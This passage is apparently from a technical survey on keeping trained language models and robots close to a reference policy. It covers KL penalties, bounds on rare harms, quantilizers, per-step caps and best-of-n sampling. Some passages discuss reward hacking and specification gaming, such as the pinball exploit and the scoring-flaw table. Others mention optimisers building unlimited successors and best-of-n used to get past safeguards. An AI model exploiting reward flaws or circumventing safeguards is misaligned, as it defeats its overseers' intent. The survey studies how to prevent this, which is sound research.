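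They tested the argument on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by rewarding it equally for producing a 1 or a 2. Across many penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, mostly 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. The formula explains why 1 remains more likely than 2 but not why 2 disappears, so the training process probably adds to the collapse. When they raised the reward for good answers that are unlikely under the reference, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often, with either direction of KL.

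*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the penalty only has to keep the policy near the reference.

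The evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. *The Choice of Divergence* reports a benefit from changing the penalty, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee diversity. A developer who needs the system to keep several behaviours should measure whether it has kept them.

### Forgetting old skills

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that imitating example answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Imitation minimises the forward KL to a new task's answers, while reinforcement learning in effect minimises a reverse KL. The textbook picture suggests the opposite result, because reverse KL is mode-seeking and should move probability quickly from an old peak to a new one.

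A simulation with bell curves suggests why. One peak represented old knowledge and another the new task, and Chen and colleagues measured how much the model's distribution overlapped each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with one peak lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL, as textbooks predict. A model that started with two peaks lost 0.12 under the forward KL but kept the old peak largely intact under the reverse KL, which shifted the spare peak to the new task. In the language model experiments, removing the KL penalty to the starting model made little difference in most comparisons. The researchers instead credit training the model on its own outputs.

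The forward KL from the reference is slightly better than the reverse KL for detecting forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The forward KL from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the reverse KL explained 93%. In language models the forward KL explained 71%, so it is a useful but less precise warning sign there.

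### A small reverse KL can hide a large forward KL

Suppose the reference solves a problem by a certain method 10% of the time and the system now uses it once in a million attempts. If the other methods keep their proportions, the reverse KL is 0.105 nats and the forward KL is 1.06. A penalty on the reverse KL would do little to restore the method.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both directions of the KL divergence in a model under such a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked and was about to decline. They then resumed training from that point, using the peak model as the reference and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. After 100 more steps, heavier weights had cut the reverse KL drastically, but the forward KL had fallen much more slowly and remained disproportionately large.

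Penalty weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in the AIME24 score. A weight of 1 prevented the decline, but the model also stopped improving. Huang and colleagues conclude that the lighter penalties let the model narrow to a few shortcuts that the reference already used, while the heaviest also suppressed useful exploration. Another common method of estimating the reverse KL gave similar results.

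Their alternative puts one correct answer from the reference into every group of 16 training answers and changes the objective so that the model can learn from it. The average over three competition tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. They chose checkpoints by AIME24 score, which inflates the result on that test, but scores on the other two also improved. The method did less well with a training algorithm that often discarded the reference's answers, where the forward KL was larger and scores on general knowledge tests fell slightly.

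These experiments concern mathematical skill, and losing a solution method is only analogous to losing a warning. But the measurements apply directly to any specification that relies on a reverse KL penalty to preserve behaviour. A developer who reports only the reverse KL omits the measurement most likely to reveal that behaviour has been lost.

### Forward KL among correct answers only

A forward KL penalty would help to keep the lost method, but it would also help to keep the reference's errors. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting the forward KL into three parts. They compare how often each model is correct, how it distributes its correct answers, and how it distributes its incorrect ones. The proposed penalty, CoKL, keeps only the comparison of correct answers:

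CoKL = D(Q⁺‖P⁺)

Q⁺ is the reference's distribution given that the answer is correct, and P⁺ is the system's. If the reference uses two valid methods equally often, CoKL encourages the system to do the same, but the system can stop making mistakes without being penalized.

The paper also calculates how much an ordinary penalty reduces accuracy. If the reference is right half the time, each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the penalty weight is 0.1, then the best policy is correct 99.995% of the time under a reverse KL penalty but only 95.2% under a forward KL penalty. With CoKL, the best policy is always correct and keeps the reference's mix of correct answers.

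The main experiment trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. In the table, the first number is the mathematical skill retained after chat training, where 100 means no loss and 0 means the same loss as training without a penalty. The second number is the improvement in chat, where 100 means the same gain as training without a penalty.

| Model size | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
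| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 68 / 85 | 71 / 93 | 72 / 101 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 / 102 | 73 / 98 | 75 / 101 |
| 4 billion | −340 / 78 | 45 / 102 | 46 / 104 |

The −340 means that the model lost far more mathematical ability with the reverse KL penalty than with no penalty. The number is probably so far below zero because the scale exaggerates differences when the unpenalised model loses little.

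Most of the improvement in retention comes from changing the direction of the KL divergence. CoKL retains at most about two points more than the full forward KL, and its advantage is clearer in chat. In a separate simulation with several correct actions per problem, CoKL kept more of those actions than entropy, forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon penalties did, at a similar final accuracy of about 96%.

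CoKL ignores incorrect answers, which is a serious gap in a safety specification because a system could replace harmless mistakes with dangerous ones without changing the penalty. It also needs a program that recognises correct answers, so applying it to harmful advice would bring back the problem of defining harm. CoKL could preserve good behaviour alongside a reverse KL limit, but it can't replace that limit.

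### Symmetric measures

A symmetric measure gives the same value in either order, so the developer doesn't have to choose a direction. One such measure is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two KL divergences, D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P). For the plant assistant, it is infinite whether the system adds the dangerous recommendation or drops the warning. It is also infinite if the system eliminates a mistake that the reference makes 1% of the time, so a limit on the Jeffreys divergence would block that improvement. Calculating it requires samples and probabilities from both sources, so it can't directly compare the system with human writers, whose probabilities aren't available.

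The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M gives positive probability to everything that either source can produce, so the result is always finite and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The square root of the result also satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not.

Because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, a limit on it can allow behavior that the reference never shows. For the plant assistant, recommending that the alarm be disabled in 1% of replies gives a divergence of 0.0035 nats, the same as dropping a warning that the reference gives in 1% of replies. A limit of 0.01 nats would allow the dangerous recommendation in nearly 3% of replies, whereas the same limit on reverse KL would not allow it at all.

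Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats, which is a problem for long texts. If two models' responses differ by 10 nats of KL divergence, their Jensen-Shannon divergence can be so close to this limit that it barely distinguishes them from models that differ by 100 nats. Jensen-Shannon divergence also doesn't follow the chain rule that KL divergence does, so adding up its values at each token does not give the divergence of the whole text.

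Some training methods use a weight to interpolate between the forward and reverse KL. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, changing the weight altered the student's entropy smoothly early in training but abruptly once training had converged. Setting the weight halfway therefore does not guarantee behaviour halfway between the two.

If a specification has to prevent both new harms and lost safeguards, separate limits on the forward and reverse KL are more informative than a symmetric measure. The developer can set one limit tighter than the other, and a failed test shows whether the system has gained a behaviour or lost one.

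## What a bound on the divergence says about rare harmful outcomes

A developer who limits the reverse KL, D(P‖Q), to keep out new harmful behaviour needs to know how often the system could still do harm within that limit. This depends on the size of the limit and on how often the reference does the same harm. The calculation works for any definition of harm, provided someone can say how rare it is under the reference.

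### From a budget to a probability

Sort all possible replies to a prompt into harmful and harmless ones. The system's reply is harmful with probability p and the reference's with probability q. Sorting is a form of processing, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase the divergence. Only two outcomes remain after sorting, and *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) gives the formula for the divergence in that case. It follows that

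p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D(P‖Q)

If the specification limits D(P‖Q) to d nats, p can't exceed the value at which the left side reaches d, which a computer can quickly find by trial and error. Suppose the reference causes a certain harm once in a million replies and the limit is 1 nat. At p = 9.5%, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000, or 1.09, and the second is −0.09, so the left side is 1.00. The system could therefore cause the harm in up to 9.5% of its replies.

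| Budget (nats) | Highest possible p when q is one in a million | Multiple of the reference's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 760,000 |
| 13.8 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

A system can reach these values by raising the total probability of harmful replies to p while keeping the proportions within each group the same as in the reference. Sorting replies into the two groups then loses no information about how the distributions differ, so the left side equals the divergence exactly. Tightening the bound therefore requires knowing more about the system than its divergence.

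The last row is a special case of a result in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). Restricting a distribution to a set of outputs with probability q gives a new distribution whose divergence from the original is exactly −ln q. If harmful replies have a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution, this divergence is about 13.8 nats, so a system allowed that much divergence could give harmful replies every time.

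These budgets apply to whole replies. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, which allows the harm in up to 76% of replies.

The inequality also holds for averages over prompts, because a developer can sort pairs of prompts and replies in the same way. But a bound of 0.1 nats on the average divergence would still allow the system to answer 0.7% of prompts harmfully every time and match the reference on all the others.

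### How much a safer reference helps

Making the reference a thousand times safer lowers the highest possible p by much less than a factor of a thousand. At a budget of 1 nat, it falls from 22% to 9.5% when q falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. It is 5.9% when q is one in a billion and 4.3% when q is one in a trillion.

The improvement is small because q enters the bound through its logarithm. The left side of the inequality is at least p × ln(1/q) − ln 2, since the entropy of a two-way split never exceeds ln 2. Rearranging gives a rougher limit that is easy to calculate:

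p ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

Going from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the denominator and so halves this limit.

Tightening the budget works better, but strong guarantees require tiny budgets. To keep the harm to at most ten times the reference's rate, or 10 in a million, the developer would need a budget of 0.000014 nats per reply. A model trained to do anything new would almost certainly exceed that.

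### Pinsker's inequality

A better-known way of turning a divergence into probabilities uses the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outputs, and it ranges from 0 to 1. (Van Erven and Harremoës use a version twice as large, so readers should check which one a paper means.) Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), which gives

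p ≤ q + √(d/2)

For the one-in-a-million harm, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 22% at a budget of 0.1 nats, compared with 1.2% from the two-outcome formula. At 1 nat, it gives 71% instead of 9.5%. The square root reaches 1 at 2 nats, so for budgets of 2 nats or more, including 10 nats, the inequality doesn't limit the probability.

Pinsker's inequality is so loose for rare events because it allows the same absolute increase in probability for every event, which makes it a poor choice for catastrophes. It works well for common events, so it is adequate for checking refusal rates. If the reference refuses a request half the time and the budget is 0.01 nats, both methods limit the system's refusal rate to 57.1%.

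### Outcomes that the reference never produces

Any finite budget rules out outcomes that are impossible under the reference. Cohen and colleagues consider this a major advantage of the KL divergence for safety.

The protection applies only to outcomes whose probability under the reference is exactly zero. With a bound of 10 nats, an event's probability could still rise from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference to 4.4%. Since language models rarely assign exact zeros, a developer can rely on this protection only if software blocks the outcome in the reference.

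Sampling can also fail to detect a violation. If the system produces a forbidden reply once in a million times, a sample of 10,000 replies will contain no forbidden reply 99% of the time. The divergence estimated by averaging the sample's log ratios will then be finite, although the true divergence is infinite.

### Capping the density ratio

A stricter specification limits the density ratio P(y)/Q(y) for every output y, as the worst-case measure of Vyas and colleagues does for copyright. If the ratio never exceeds c, the probability p of a harmful outcome under P is at most c times its probability q under Q. When q is one in a million, a cap of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) limits p to 2.2%, whereas a KL bound of 10 nats allows p to reach 76%.

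Any system that satisfies the cap also has a KL divergence of at most ln c, because an average of log ratios can't exceed the largest one. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the density ratio stays under any cap. Suppose a robot's movements follow a bell curve, and its new policy shifts the centre by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the density ratio keeps growing further out in the direction of the shift, so it eventually exceeds any finite cap.

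Van Erven and Harremoës describe Rényi divergences as a family with an adjustable order, which can be set between the average and the worst case. Order 1 is the KL divergence, infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the value never falls as the order rises. The order-2 divergence, which is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, is the logarithm of the average density ratio over the system's outputs. A few huge ratios affect it much more than they affect the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the ratios.

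The data-processing inequality holds for every order. For order 2, it implies that p²/q is at most e^d, so

p ≤ √(q × e^d)

A limit of 1 nat on this measure holds the one-in-a-million harm to 0.16%, and a limit of 10 nats holds it to 15%.

A cap on the density ratio is hard to verify by testing, because the output with the largest ratio may never appear. Choosing outputs by a method that enforces the cap is more reliable.

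### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer is one such method. If it picks from the top fraction f of the reference's actions, those actions become 1/f times as likely as under the reference, and all others get probability zero. The software can do this by drawing from the reference until it gets an action in the top group. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that the KL divergence of such a procedure is the negative logarithm of the group's probability under the reference, so the divergence here is −ln f.

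For a quantilizer, the KL divergence equals the logarithm of the largest ratio, so selecting from the top 1% produces a divergence of 4.6 nats. From that figure alone, an auditor using the two-outcome formula could only limit the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to 38%. If the auditor also knew that the system was a quantilizer, the limit would fall to 0.01%.

The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm follows from the same cap. Let c(y) be the cost of action y, which may be any number that isn't negative. Since P(y) is at most Q(y)/f,

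Σ P(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/f) × Σ Q(y) × c(y)

MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit. Suppose a strategy's cost is at most ten times the reference's for every possible cost function. For each action, one of those functions assigns a cost to that action alone, so the strategy can't make any action more than ten times as likely as the reference does. Raising the probabilities of the best actions to that cap until the total reaches one gives the most utility, and the result is a quantilizer.

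The cap also answers the objection that a limited optimiser might build an unlimited one and hand over its task. If a human would almost never do this, a quantilizer based on human actions will do it at most 1/f times as often as a human would.

The guarantee depends on what the utility function leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the designer's true reward into a stated part and an unstated part. Quantilizers give the best guarantee when the unstated part has an upper limit, for example when unmeasured side effects can do harm but no good. If side effects can also do unlimited good, the guarantee no longer holds, because people's ordinary actions might combine large hidden harms with equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation of the demonstrations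 has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited its flaws, for example by trapping a pinball between two bumpers, and scored lower on the true reward than quantilizers in all three tasks. Quantilizers substantially outperformed plain imitation only in a walking task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee covers exact quantilizers, which trained networks only approximate.

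### Caps that apply at every step

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Density ratios multiply across steps, so if a quantilizer picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, a sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely as under the reference distribution. A one-in-a-million disaster could then become certain, even though no single step makes any action more than ten times as likely.

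Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, turn a per-step cap into a certificate for robots. They begin with a base policy that is already fairly safe and estimate how often it breaks a safety rule. A new policy may then make any action at most α times as likely as under the base policy, in every situation. If the base policy breaks the rule with probability at most ε over a run of T steps, the new policy does so with probability at most

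ε × α^T

The bound requires no model of the environment, as long as the environment stays the same, so it can cover physical outcomes such as collisions as well as the robot's choice of actions.

The software enforces the cap by replacing the new policy's proposed action distribution with the closest one that complies. If the policies are bell curves, the replacement has to be narrower than the base policy's curve, because otherwise the ratio would grow without limit in the tails.

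In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. From about 10,000 runs, Cloete and colleagues calculated that the base policy failed with probability at most 0.009. They wanted a policy that reached the goal faster. They had cut the number of decisions per second by a factor of ten to keep the number of steps, T, small. With T = 21, the certified upper bound on the failure probability rises to about 0.1 at α = 1.12, where the robot finished only about 2% sooner. The bound reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, at about α = 1.25. With runs of 100 steps, it would have reached 1 at about α = 1.05.

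Actual failures were much rarer than the certificate allowed. Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 tests at each setting and calculated upper limits on the failure probability from the results. For a policy trained under the cap, those limits stayed near 0.025, including at α = 100, while the certified figure climbed from 0.009 to 1. A policy trained without regard to the hazard, and held to the cap by software only in deployment, failed far more often at α = 100. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the new policy uses its whole allowance at every step on actions that lead to failure, and training a robot for speed does little to encourage that.

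It is also hard to establish that q is small. If N test runs are all safe, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Certifying that q is at most one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million safe runs. After 10,000 safe runs, a developer can claim only that q is at most about 3 in 10,000 with the same confidence. At that q, a KL bound of 1 nat allows the harm in up to 18% of cases, compared with 9.5% when q is one in a million.

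### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to improve a language model's answers without further training. It draws n replies from the reference, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return a harmful reply only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. If each draw is harmful with probability q, the probability p of returning a harmful reply is therefore at most n × q, however the reward model scores the replies.

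Papers commonly give the KL divergence of this method as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking the replies. Let u be the share of the reference's replies that score below a given reply. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, the density is n × u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of the two densities. The log of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n over the winning replies, the average log ratio is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

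Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the reference has two equally likely replies, one of which scores higher. With n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n becomes, because a system that always gives the better reply has a divergence of ln 2 from the reference. The formula keeps growing because it assumes that every extra draw can bring a better reply.

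The error is small when the same reply is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely reply. For n = 4, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no reply has a probability above about 1 in 2,400. Long essays easily meet that condition, unlike one-word answers and stock refusals. For cases that don't meet it, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the reference's probability for the winning reply. They conjecture that on average this estimate never falls below the true divergence, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

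*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to infinitely many possible outputs and to rewards with ties. The formula is exact if no two outputs share a reward and the rewards are spread continuously, which requires infinitely many outputs. A language model with a limit on reply length has finitely many outputs, so the formula is always an approximation for it.

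Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000, for which the formula gives a divergence of about 10 nats. If the reward model ranks the one-in-a-million harm above everything else, the harm occurs whenever it appears among the 60,000 draws, which has a probability of 5.8%. The two-outcome formula, which uses only the divergence, gives an upper limit of 76%. Mroueh's bound on the order-2 Rényi divergence lowers that limit to 17%.

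The rise in harm accounts for only 0.58 of the 10 nats. The rest comes mainly from choosing the highest-scoring replies among the harmless ones. Another system could reach the same 10 nats solely by making the harm more likely, without changing the relative probabilities of the other replies, so two systems with equal divergence can carry very different risks.

A system with a lower KL divergence from the reference can be more likely to cause a rare harm. Best-of-4 sampling and a quantilizer that picks from the top 40% of the reference distribution both beat a single draw from the reference 80% of the time. Best-of-4 has the lower divergence, 0.64 nats against 0.92, but it makes a rare, high-scoring harm four times as likely, while the quantilizer makes it 2.5 times as likely.

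Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare training methods. They found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar improvement in reward. Some changes add divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter the model's behaviour substantially. If a divergence budget proved safe for one method, that is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe for another.

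The cap of n also weakens if the software selects more than once. In a variant that Beirami and colleagues discuss, it picks the best of n continuations for each block of text instead of the best of n whole replies. This reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples. But the ratios for the blocks multiply, as they do for robots, so picking the best of 4 for each of five blocks permits a ratio of up to 1,024. Attackers can also draw many replies themselves and keep the one they want, and Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n to get around models' safeguards.

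### Limiting total variation instead

Total variation is symmetric, and a cap on it directly limits the change in any event's probability. But a cap of 0.05 allows any event, however rare, to become up to 5 percentage points more likely. The one-in-a-million harm could rise to 5%, and so could a harm that the reference never causes.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a system maximising expected reward under a cap on total variation from the reference raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted policy. The cap limits how much probability the system may move, and moving it to a bizarre action uses up no more of the cap than moving it to a common one. The system therefore moves all it can to whichever action scores best. People use such limits because they suspect that the highest-scoring behaviour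 is bad, so this is the worst way for the system to use the allowance.

In the following example, an assistant can give an ordinary answer, give a good one or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The last two columns show the policy with the highest expected reward under each limit. Both policies have a KL divergence of about 0.49 nats.

| Action | Reward | Reference | Total variation at most 0.05 | KL divergence at most 0.49 nats |
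| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Good answer | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 1 in a million | 5% | 4 in a million |

Under the KL limit, making the exploit common would use much of the allowed divergence for little extra reward, so the system gives more good answers instead. But if the exploit's reward were high enough, the system under the KL limit would also use it about 5% of the time, the rate the two-outcome formula allows at 0.49 nats.

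Total variation can also be close to its maximum of 1 when the risk is modest. By Mroueh's formulas, best-of-60,000 sampling can have a total variation distance of 0.9998 from the reference, but it can't raise the probability of the one-in-a-million harm above 6%.

The table below lists what each limit guarantees for a harm with probability q under the reference. The example limits in the third column are not equally strict.

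| What the specification limits | Guarantee | Example | Highest p when q is one in a million | Highest p when q is zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | Two-outcome formula | 10 nats | 76% | 0 |
| KL divergence, using only Pinsker's inequality | p ≤ q + √(d/2) | 10 nats | No limit | No limit |
| Order-2 Rényi divergence | p ≤ √(q × e^d) | 10 nats | 15% | 0 |
| Density ratio | p ≤ c × q | c = e¹⁰ | 2.2% | 0 |
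| Density ratio at every step | p ≤ α^T × q | α = 1.12, T = 21 | 0.0011% | 0 |
| Fraction used by a quantilizer | p ≤ q/f | Top 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Number of draws in best-of-n | p ≤ n × q | n = 60,000 | 6% | 0 |
| Total variation | p ≤ q + cap | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |

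## How training holds a model near its reference

Developers can build closeness to a reference into training in two ways. A hard budget sets a limit d and accepts only policies within it:

maximise E_P[ r(y) ] subject to D(P‖Q) ≤ d

A KL penalty sets no limit and charges for divergence instead:

maximise E_P[ r(y) ] − β × D(P‖Q)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, E_P is the average over the system's outputs, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

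For a fixed reward, a penalty on divergence and a hard limit on it lead to the same policies. Suppose the best policy under some penalty has a divergence of 2 nats. Any other policy within 2 nats has no larger a penalty, so if it also had a higher reward, it would have been the best policy instead. The original policy is therefore also the best under a hard limit of 2 nats. A lower penalty weight β corresponds to a looser limit.

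### The best policy under a penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Multiply each output's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

P*(y) = Q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

A short proof appears in Zhang (2026), *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β ln(P*(y)/Q(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes Q cancel:

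E_P[ r(y) ] − β × D(P‖Q) = β ln Z − β × D(P‖P*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the other term is smallest only when P equals P*, so P* is the unique best policy.

Suppose the reference gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 5.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 5 | β = 1 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
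| A | 0 | 90% | 86.8% | 34.2% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 0% |
| C | 5 | 1% | 2.6% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.011 | 1.95 | 4.61 |

At β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.90, 0.09 × e = 0.245 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.484. They add up to 2.629, so C gets about 56% of the probability. This policy's penalised reward is ln 2.629, or 0.97, compared with 0.14 for the unchanged reference and 5 − 4.61 = 0.39 for always answering C.

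The effect of a penalty, unlike that of a budget, depends on the scale of the reward. If someone doubles all three rewards and leaves β at 1, C rises to 99.3% and the divergence to 4.53 nats. Under a hard budget of 1.95 nats, doubling the rewards would change nothing. A specification that states only β therefore gives little information about how far the model may move.

If rewards are known to lie between 0 and R, β does imply a limit. Z is then at least 1, so the density ratio of the best policy never exceeds e^(R/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e¹⁰, so the one-in-a-million harm from the previous section can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. At β = 0.001, a common setting for reasoning models, the cap is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. These caps apply to the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

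A single β also lets the divergence vary between prompts. When all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the best policy matches the reference. It diverges most on prompts where the choice of answer affects the reward most. An average over prompts can hide this variation.

Outputs with zero probability under the reference keep zero probability, and every other output keeps a positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the second fact as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak. In the earlier calculation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as another. The less likely answer still has a positive probability, but it would never be sampled in practice.

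The same paper splits the penalty into two parts:

−D(P‖Q) = entropy of P + E_P[ ln Q(y) ]

The penalty's entropy term favours varied outputs, while its other term favours outputs with high probability under the reference. If the reference gives every output the same probability, only the entropy term matters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the penalty then only encourages random exploration.

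### The reward as evidence

The formula for P* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the strength of the evidence gives a posterior probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) proposed this reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In the example, the odds of C against A start at 1 to 90. At β = 1 the reward multiplies them by e⁵, about 148, giving 1.6 to 1. At β = 5 it multiplies them by only e, about 2.7, giving 1 to 33.

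"Evidence" here stands for the assumption that the model is optimal according to the reward. The term is partly figurative, because nobody observes any data. The developer sets that assumption's weight by choosing β.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why training without a penalty fails. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability on a lower-scoring output reduces the average. They cite examples from translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and code generation, where models became less fluent and more repetitive. With a penalty, the target is a whole distribution, which a model that produces only one output does not match.

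"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Generative Distributional Control achieves comparable results without reinforcement learning, by minimising the forward KL from a target distribution instead of maximising a reward. Maximising reward without a divergence makes models degenerate, so the paper attributes the success to the divergence. The argument is persuasive about the algorithm, but the target still depends on the reward, and a bad reward produces a bad target under either method.

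The Bayesian reading also separates two ways for training to go wrong. The target P* may be undesirable, or the model may fail to reach it. In principle, a developer can check for the second failure. At the optimum,

β ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) − r(y)

has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. In the example at β = 1, it is −0.967 for A, B and C alike. If the value varies widely across sampled answers, the model hasn't reached its target. Zhang turns this equation into a training method that adjusts the model until the differences are as small as possible.

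Some targets don't need training. If a dialogue system must never curse, the target assigns zero probability to every text with a curse and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. Software can sample from this target exactly by drawing texts from the reference and discarding any that contain a curse. If 2% of the reference's texts contain curses, the target's divergence from the reference is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats.

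Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't yet explain why reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022. The formula for P* partly explains this. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best policy raises the average reward by exactly σ × √(2D).

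### From control theory to chatbots

The idea is older than language models. In 2006, Emanuel Todorov described control problems in which the penalty for steering a system is the KL divergence from how it would behave if left alone. Researchers called this approach KL control. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence generation in 2017, in work they described as conservative fine-tuning. The network first learned from data, then trained on a reward while a KL penalty kept it close to what it had learned.

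Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Because it is hard to predict how much divergence a given β will produce, they also tried adjusting β during training. They raised it when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, so that the penalty approximated a hard budget.

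InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, made this method standard. Its training subtracted the penalty from the reward and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its R1 reasoning model, moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. This changes what the penalty does, as the experiments below show.

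An adaptive coefficient can overshoot its target. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) discusses the same technique for limits on expected costs, such as safety violations. It reports that a naively tuned coefficient can oscillate around the limit and exceed it, and that a more elaborate controller reduces the problem. A developer who relies on an adaptive β should therefore check the final model's divergence rather than assume it matches the target.

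### Fixed and moving references

Some training methods, of which trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the best known, limit the divergence from the latest version of the model instead of the original reference. At each update, TRPO looks for the best policy within a small divergence of the current one, because its estimate of the improvement is reliable only near the current policy. As Milosevic and colleagues explain, TRPO puts the current policy first in the divergence and averages over the situations that this policy visits. The divergence is therefore a forward KL to a reference that changes with every update.

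Milosevic and colleagues note that a trust region leaves the goal of training unchanged, whereas a fixed penalty shifts it. A trust region therefore suits someone who trusts the reward, but it doesn't keep the model near a trusted source, because it limits only how fast the model changes during training and not how far it ends up from that source.

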